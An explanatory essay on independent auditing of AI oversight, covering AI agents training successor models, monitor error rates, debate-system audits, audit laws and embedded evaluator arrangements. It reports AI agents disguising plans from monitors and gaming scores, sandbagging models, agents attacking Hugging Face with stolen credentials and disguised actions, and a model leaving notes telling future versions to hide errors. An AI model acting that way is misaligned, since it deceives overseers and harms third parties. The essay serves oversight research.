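The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and also did so on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic says the methods achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

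Several of the safeguards depended on Claude, and others did not:

| Safeguard | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Keeping the unseen benchmark away from the agents | The operating system |
| Checking that the trained model was still capable | Standard tests with known answers or fixed rules |
| Checking the benchmarks before use | People, who read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each |
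| Approving each method's code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Looking for cheating afterwards | An automated monitor, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming each case |
| Testing the finished model in long conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played the tester and graded the answers |

The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed cheating were all the same model. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of them, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best. The count includes only the cases that the monitoring caught, and there may have been more, because a reviewer with the same habits as the agents may excuse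 shortcuts that they find reasonable.

The unseen benchmark provides better evidence because an agent that had fooled the monitor still had no access to the benchmark's questions. The capability check was fairly lenient because it rejected a method only if the loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. In practice, it allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

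Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the inductive step. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a combined index of benchmarks. This version had received some initial training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could change Opus only by writing training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, Opus reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

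The score came from Petri, a tool that uses a model to invent scenarios and provoke bad behaviour. In the experiments with small models, nobody had used Petri to select the methods, so it was a fresh test. In this experiment, Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score, so some of the improvement may come from learning what scores well on Petri. The researchers guarded against one form of this by rejecting any solution that made Opus more likely to recognise when it was being tested. They didn't examine whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

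These results show that a model can improve a slightly stronger successor on faults that people already know how to measure. They provide little evidence about new or rare faults, which have no benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn that a more reward-seeking agent could tamper with the scoring or manipulate the evaluation. They say their own agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

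### The case for relying on the model anyway

Developers could bar a model from helping to check related models, but people would then have to do the work, and they might miss more. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* says that a language model can usually do a short text task that doesn't need perfect reliability, even when the task is evaluating another language model. Models already did such work better than unselected online workers, so the company kept people for tasks where it wanted to be sure of better input. People can also cost more. Chen and colleagues estimated that their agents cost about $4 an hour, while they paid each human researcher $150.

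A mediocre check of every transcript can also find more faults than a careful check of a small sample. Suppose that 100 out of a million transcripts contain a serious fault. People have time to read 10,000 transcripts, and they recognise 90% of the faults they come across. If they choose transcripts at random, they will find about one fault. If a model instead reads all million and flags half of the faulty transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, people will have about 10,000 flagged transcripts to read and will find 45 faults.

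Even a biased checker can give an accurate estimate of how common a fault is, if its error rates are known. Suppose a model flags 80% of faulty transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 8% of a new batch, a standard correction from medical testing gives the true share of faulty transcripts:

(0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 4%.

The checker can have the same developer, the same training data and even some of the same faults as the model under test. The correction still works as long as both error rates are accurate for that model.

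Those rates come from tests on earlier systems, and a successor may be better at getting past the checker or share more of its blind spots. Suppose 4% of the successor's transcripts are faulty and the checker flags only 20% of those. It will then flag 5.6% of the whole batch, and the same correction will give an estimated fault rate of 0.8%, a fifth of the true rate. To detect this change, the developer must remeasure the checker's error rates for each generation, using faults that people found or planted without the checker's help.

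## What would an independent audit of AI oversight require?

A developer that measures its own checker's error rates has a conflict of interest, because it chooses which faults to plant and when to stop testing, and it usually has a product to release. An outside auditor can reduce this conflict, but not if the developer pays the auditor, lends it the model that reads the logs, and picks the logs.

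Independence therefore has four parts:

- Incentives: who selects the auditor, pays it and can dismiss it.
- Tools: which models and code the auditor uses.
- Evidence: who chooses the tests and holds the correct answers.
- Access: how freely the auditor can examine the weights, training data and logs, and question staff.

An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. A university team with no financial ties to a developer may still grade transcripts with that developer's model. The developer always has to provide access, so independent access means that the auditor decides what to inspect and can tell when something is missing.

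### Who pays the auditor?

The strongest evidence on incentives comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

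Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
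4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

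The first three changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. When accuracy pay started a year later, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, although the researchers had no randomised comparison for it.

An AI regulator could copy most of this design, but Gujarat had advantages that AI auditing may lack. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to assign them at random. The colleges could also measure the same chimney again, so everyone knew what an accurate report was.

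A flat fee may not be enough to make an AI auditor independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that an auditor may still expect future work, or access to future models, to depend on favourable findings. An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. In other fields, rules on independence often treat a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that divided its work equally among five AI developers would get 20% of its fees from each. Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could fund audits instead, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

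### How much does the auditor need to see?

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box access" for access to everything around the model, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

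They argue that tests of outputs can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Even after hundreds of even-handed answers, the next one could be slanted. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations would be stronger evidence that it doesn't adapt its answers this way. In a debate system, outputs also reveal little about the payoffs or the program that turns verdicts into rewards.

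Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on outputs. They consider black-box access the minimum every auditor should have, and full access to the training process often unnecessary. The same data and training method can produce models that behave differently, so auditors can't establish how a particular model behaves by examining its data and training method. Auditors run black-box tests on the actual system, and can reuse them when its design changes. Cen and Alur accept that these tests aren't always sufficient, since they can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Their main disagreement with Casper and colleagues is over how much further access should be standard.

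Current language models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so one argument for black-box tests is weak for them. The argument is that people can misreport their preferences when their hiring decisions are audited, whereas an AI system's answers are guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors examined five models. Colleagues had trained some of the models to underperform on certain tests, and the rest were harmless. The auditors spent 160 hours analysing transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, and classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours in which they could train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than coin flips would get on average. Training on a single correct example restored the full ability of every underperforming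 model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform. The counts come from one team and five models, and the colleagues who built the models were trying to fool the auditors.

In a larger test, auditors gained less from white-box access than Casper and colleagues' argument suggests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for one country's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as the auditor, questioning each model and making ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

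| What the auditor could use | Attempts in which one of ten guesses was right |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that altered activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box tools with a helper model. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and made the auditor worse on others. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The success rates also overstate how well a real audit would do, because nobody in a real audit would know which of the ten guesses was right.

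These results show how well one AI auditor used its access, and a better auditor may be able to do far more with the same access. When the agent was able to make the target continue a text but had no helper model to write the texts, it didn't try this at all in two thirds of its attempts. People may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game, run by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

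A developer can also weaken an audit through the conditions it sets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safeguards on a deployed model can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can leave an auditor with too few results to draw statistical conclusions.

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers but not copy the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for what a developer has left out by sampling logs at random, accounting for its computing power to check for undisclosed models, and giving employees a protected way to report problems. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should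 count that against it.

### Whose tests and whose tools?

Full access is of limited use if the developer knows the tests in advance. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits with the plants beforehand, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges repeated the measurements without warning. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI, where a developer that knows the tests can change how a model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to run tests in secure environments where the developer cannot observe or influence them.

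The auditor's tools can mislead it too, as the rigged disassembler misled the victim of Thompson's compiler attack. An auditor takes a similar risk if it lets the developer's model summarise the developer's logs.

Summaries can weaken an audit even when nobody has tampered with them. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agents could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing tool, had already held with the target model. These agents found the planted behaviour in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only talk to the target. They questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 for agents without summaries. The summaries did help with some other behaviours, so they are useful as a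 supplement, but they may lead an auditor to stop looking for anything else.

AuditBench also relies on related models. One version of Claude wrote the conversations that planted the behaviours in half of the 56 models, and another version looked for those behaviours. This may have made them easier or harder to find, and the results don't distinguish between the two. An auditor who uses one developer's models both to create test faults and to search for them has the same problem.

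### How to audit a debate system

Suppose an auditor examines a system like the one Kenton and colleagues built, with Bob criticising Alice's solutions. A thorough audit could have six steps, aimed at the assumptions that a debate can't fully check for itself:

1. Recompute the payoffs. The auditor takes the judge's votes from the raw logs, calculates the rewards with its own program and compares them with the rewards that training used.
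2. Test the judge. The trained debaters argue over questions whose answers only the auditor knows. The auditor records how often the judge accepts correct answers and, separately, how often it accepts wrong ones.
3. Plant known flaws. People write flawed solutions without help from the developer's models, then count how many of the flaws Bob exposes and how often the judge believes him.
4. Change the lineage. The auditor replaces Bob with an unrelated model and repeats the test. It then restores Bob and replaces the judge.
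5. Stage a fault in the debate itself. In a sealed copy of the system, the auditor alters the scoring program and checks whether either debater reports the change.
6. Read a random sample. People examine debates drawn from the full logs, without AI summaries.

Recomputing the payoffs catches mistakes in the scoring program, but not an attack that altered the recorded votes as well. To detect that, the auditor should run the judge again on some saved debates. Verdicts vary a little by chance, so a single changed vote would not suggest tampering, but a consistent difference from the recorded votes would need an explanation.

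The auditor has to test the judge against trained debaters, because they may have learned to exploit it. The auditor also records two acceptance rates, because a failing judge can still have high overall accuracy.

Planted flaws can show which part of the system is failing. Suppose Bob exposes 60 of 100 planted flaws and the judge believes him about 40 of them. The system catches 40% of the flaws, and the developer knows that of the 60 it misses, Bob failed to expose 40 and failed to convince the judge about the other 20.

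Suppose an unrelated critic exposes only 50 of the same flaws, including 20 of the 40 that Bob missed. The new critic is weaker overall, but its results show that a model could have found at least half of what Bob missed. If it had found none of the 40, the auditor couldn't tell whether those flaws are hard for any model or whether the two critics share a blind spot. Replacing the critic and the judge separately matters because a judge may favour a critic from its own model family, and replacing both at once would hide this.

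The staged fault needs two versions. In one, the altered program lets both debaters win every game. In the other, it lets only Alice win, which gives Bob a reason to report it. Suppose Bob can see the altered file in both cases, and reports it in 45 of 50 trials when it harms him but in only 5 of 50 when it benefits him. He can evidently recognise the fault, but usually stays silent when he gains from it. His reports should go straight to the auditor. If Bob reports both versions every time, that is weaker evidence that he would report a real fault than it seems, since he may have realised he was being tested.

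### What a clean sample proves

The last step raises the question of how many debates people have to read. As an illustration, suppose they read 300 at random and find no wrong verdicts. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 debates without an error is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

At an error rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

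This assumes that the readers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 40%, the sample shows only that the rate of errors they can recognise is at most about 1%, and the total error rate could be as high as 2.5% (1% ÷ 0.4).

| Share of errors that readers recognise | Highest plausible error rate after 300 clean debates | Clean debates needed to bring this down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | About 300 |
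| 40% | 2.5% | About 750 |
| 10% | 10% | About 3,000 |

The auditor can estimate the readers' detection rate by adding debates with known errors to the sample, but that estimate is uncertain too. If readers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 31%, which would raise the limit from 2.5% to about 3.2%. Real errors may also be harder to recognise than planted ones. A larger sample doesn't help with errors that no reader can recognise.

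The calculation also depends on drawing the sample from all the debates. If the developer leaves out a day's logs, the result doesn't apply to that day. Ruling out rare errors this way also takes much more reading. To show that fewer than one verdict in 10,000 is wrong, readers who never miss an error would need to read about 30,000 debates and find no wrong verdicts. At 15 minutes each, that is 7,500 hours of reading, compared with 75 hours for the original 300.

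### Can auditors use AI themselves?

Few audit teams could spend 7,500 hours reading, so auditors will need AI too. Whether this compromises their independence depends on what they have to take on trust.

AI is most useful to an auditor as a source of leads. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to verify whether evidence fits a suspected behaviour but hard to think of the right behaviour to suspect. If a model points to an altered line of code, for example, an engineer can check the line without trusting the model.

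| How the auditor uses AI | Is the audit still independent? |
|---|---|
| To find faults that people then confirm | Yes, even with the developer's own model, as long as the auditor doesn't treat a lack of findings as proof of safety |
| To write analysis software | Yes, if people test the software on cases with known results |
| To choose which debates people read | Only if people also read a random sample |
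| To grade large numbers of debates | In part, if the auditor has measured the model's error rates on the current system with faults that people planted |
| To summarise evidence that people never see | No, if the developer or a related model produces the summaries |
| To supply the correct answers for a test | No, unless people can verify the answers some other way |

The fifth use may be hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI summaries to give auditors information that is too sensitive to share directly. This would be safer if auditors chose the model and a few of their staff could check some of the summaries against the originals on site.

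A model from another developer is a better choice, though it may still share some errors with the audited system. The auditor should also run the model on its own computers where possible, since a developer that hosts the auditor's model could see the tests.

### Questions without known answers

An auditor can recompute payoffs, inspect code and stage faults without knowing whether the debaters' answers are true. But testing the judge requires known correct answers, and reviewing a sample of debates requires people who can recognise a wrong verdict. Debate is most valuable on questions where neither is available, such as whether a new model covertly pursues aims of its own.

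An auditor can create known answers to such questions by planting the aims, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. But a detection rate measured on planted behaviour could overstate or understate how often an audit would catch behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges in ordinary training, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident, because models trained directly to underperform don't need to reason about the plan in writing.

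For some other questions, the auditor can get the answer later. Debaters could argue about the result of an experiment that is still running, and the auditor could later check the judge's verdict against the result. Or a team of experts could spend weeks on a question that the judge had to settle in minutes. Both methods measure the judge's actual error rate, but only on questions that someone can eventually answer, and the judge may do worse on the rest.

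An audit's conclusions about the remaining questions depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which a starting presumption stands until the evidence overturns it. If the auditor presumes that a debate system is reliable, 20 debates without an error leave that presumption in place, although a system that is wrong 5% of the time would pass this test more than a third of the time. If the auditor instead presumes that the error rate is at least 1%, the developer needs about 300 error-free debates to overturn it. When nobody can answer a question, no debate about it can be counted as error-free. A system presumed reliable would then pass without any evidence, whereas the developer of a system presumed unreliable would have to justify the system's verdicts in some other way.

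## Do present audit arrangements meet these conditions?

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Illinois had already become the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. These arrangements improve access more than they improve incentives or tools. Developers usually still choose their evaluators, and evaluators may need the developer's own model to review the evidence.

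### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill before it became law, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor that reports violations could still lose the next year's contract, because the developer chooses an auditor each year rather than being assigned one at random, as plants in Gujarat were.

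The law gives auditors broad access. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that developers must open all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. But the audit's scope is narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether a company does what it has promised. If a company promises to have an AI judge grade its safety tests, an auditor could confirm that the judge graded them all without finding out whether the grades were right. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, as Skadden notes, so how they use AI graders themselves will depend on what those standards come to require.

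Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires independent audits. It also describes how Illinois protects employees who report problems, through an anonymous internal channel and a state hotline. Such reports could reveal evidence that a developer has kept from its auditor.

California lawmakers have considered two other designs. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among several certifiers, each certifier would have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

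The European Union's AI Act does better on incentives. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the developer neither picks nor hires the evaluator. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. But Article 92 allows investigations without requiring regular audits. The Commission can use it when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. The Act leaves the details to implementing rules, where any restriction on evaluators' use of AI graders would belong.

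### What the companies have promised

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). This assessment covers more than the Illinois audit, because a monitor that misses most faults isn't operating as intended, even if the company runs it as promised.

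Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each company can pick its own auditor, and the auditor can use that company's models as graders. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure that any problems the auditor finds are fixed.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when both promised to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before its release, as evaluators used to do, would have been too late to catch the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as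 on its models. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms are as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

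| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Code, data, training results and model versions that bear on agreed claims |
| Staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about excluded topics | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
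| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it prints |

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a regulator appoints those examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. A Reuters story carried by NDTV reports that experts have raised this concern about both companies, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which the companies approved which non-public information could appear.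 Anthropic's new terms are better because METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This weakens one of the best ways for an auditor to learn that something is missing. Apollo can publish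 what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but considers all four assessors good choices. He has more doubts about the arrangement with Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so he thinks the work looks like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

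The subjects of OpenAI's assessments are more encouraging than their terms. None of them concerns debate, but several cover parts that a debate system would also have. Apollo will receive results from training runs, including rewards and the models' available reasoning. An auditor who had the rewards and the programs that produced them could recompute the payoffs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. It also plans to test a monitor in a separate assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

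These assessors have reason to be careful with AI graders. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly produce what a grader scores highly rather than what users ask for. A model that has learned to do this for its training grader may also do it for an auditor's grader, especially if the two graders are related.

### When rivals test each other

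Competing developers could avoid some of these problems by auditing each other, since each has its own models and no wish to flatter the other. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's models through a programming interface. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that such tests work better when organisations compare findings, because no single team can explore every useful test idea.

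In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better than a Claude model, so the exchange was not simply self-serving. But the two companies' interests aren't zero-sum. Both may lose if the public loses trust in AI, and each knows that the other will test it in return. Each may therefore prefer to test the other leniently, like debaters who both benefit from a falsehood. Each company also decides how much access to give the other.

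### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then investigated on OpenAI's premises. They were unusually open about the conditions they worked under in their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

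The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also had reason to be gentle because METR needs good relationships with developers to do its work, and they knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions.

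The investigation covered seven agreed questions. OpenAI added one of them, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

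The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The investigators spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But they couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.

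OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back, for a total of six days instead of the planned two, and gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler search for agents that used a shared message board. To check whether anything was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This check didn't require them to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts, but it did rely on a copy of the board that OpenAI had supplied.

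The auditors had less protection against tampering by the agents. Over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised as something else. The disguises the auditors found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but the auditors couldn't rule out that other agents had altered the records. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the messages before OpenAI copied them.

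The investigators also had far too much to read. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had contained only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken 65,000 hours, and many were several times longer. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

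OpenAI also controlled how well this tool worked. Its safety filters interfered with the analysis until the company turned some of them off for the investigators. It also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it made the error worse by suggesting that the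 first account may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis, but doubted they would have detected any. UA.News reports that, according to OpenAI, Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A model with that habit is poorly suited to reviewing records of its own misconduct.

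Using another developer's model might have helped, but it could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. The investigators could have avoided this by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines. Even running it on only a sample of the transcripts would have let them see where its account differed from Sol's. They say that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Their conclusions are stronger where people checked the original records than where they depend on Sol's summaries of what the agents were trying to do.

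### Proposed standards and the objections to them

Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale for audits, with four AI Assurance Levels. These range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The scale would help readers distinguish a six-week review of one company's tests from a permanent team with full access, both of which companies can describe as independent assessment. The Hugging Face investigation would fall well short of the top level, because it lasted six days and couldn't rule out altered records. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the proposal. They know the work well, but their organisations could benefit from greater demand for audits.

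One objection is cost. The free model use in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $67,000 a day, excluding salaries. A nonprofit might be unable to do the work without such help, but accepting it makes the nonprofit depend on the developer for its tools. An industry levy would have to cover computing as well as staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions.

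Developers also object that audits could expose secrets. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. On-site work and redactions reduce the risk of a leak. But an auditor may need the same secrets to explain a finding, and when a developer redacts the evidence, readers have to take the auditor's conclusion on trust. A second auditor with the same access could repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would give readers some evidence of the first auditor's accuracy without revealing the secrets.

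The shortage of auditors is harder to overcome. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, while a small team of evaluators will spend most of its time keeping up with documents. He calls anything beyond the areas they reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

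Krell's objection is too pessimistic about work that comes in short pieces. At 15 minutes a debate, six people can read a random sample of 300 in about two working days. But 300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take them more than a year of full-time reading. They would have to read extracts or rely on AI, so the objection is much stronger for records like those of the Hugging Face attack.

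More staff would help, but they would have to come from a small field. If only a handful of auditors were qualified, a regulator would have little room to assign them at random. Auditors could also share blind spots if companies rely on the same few organisations. METR is now an evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a certain kind of fault, they may miss it at both companies.
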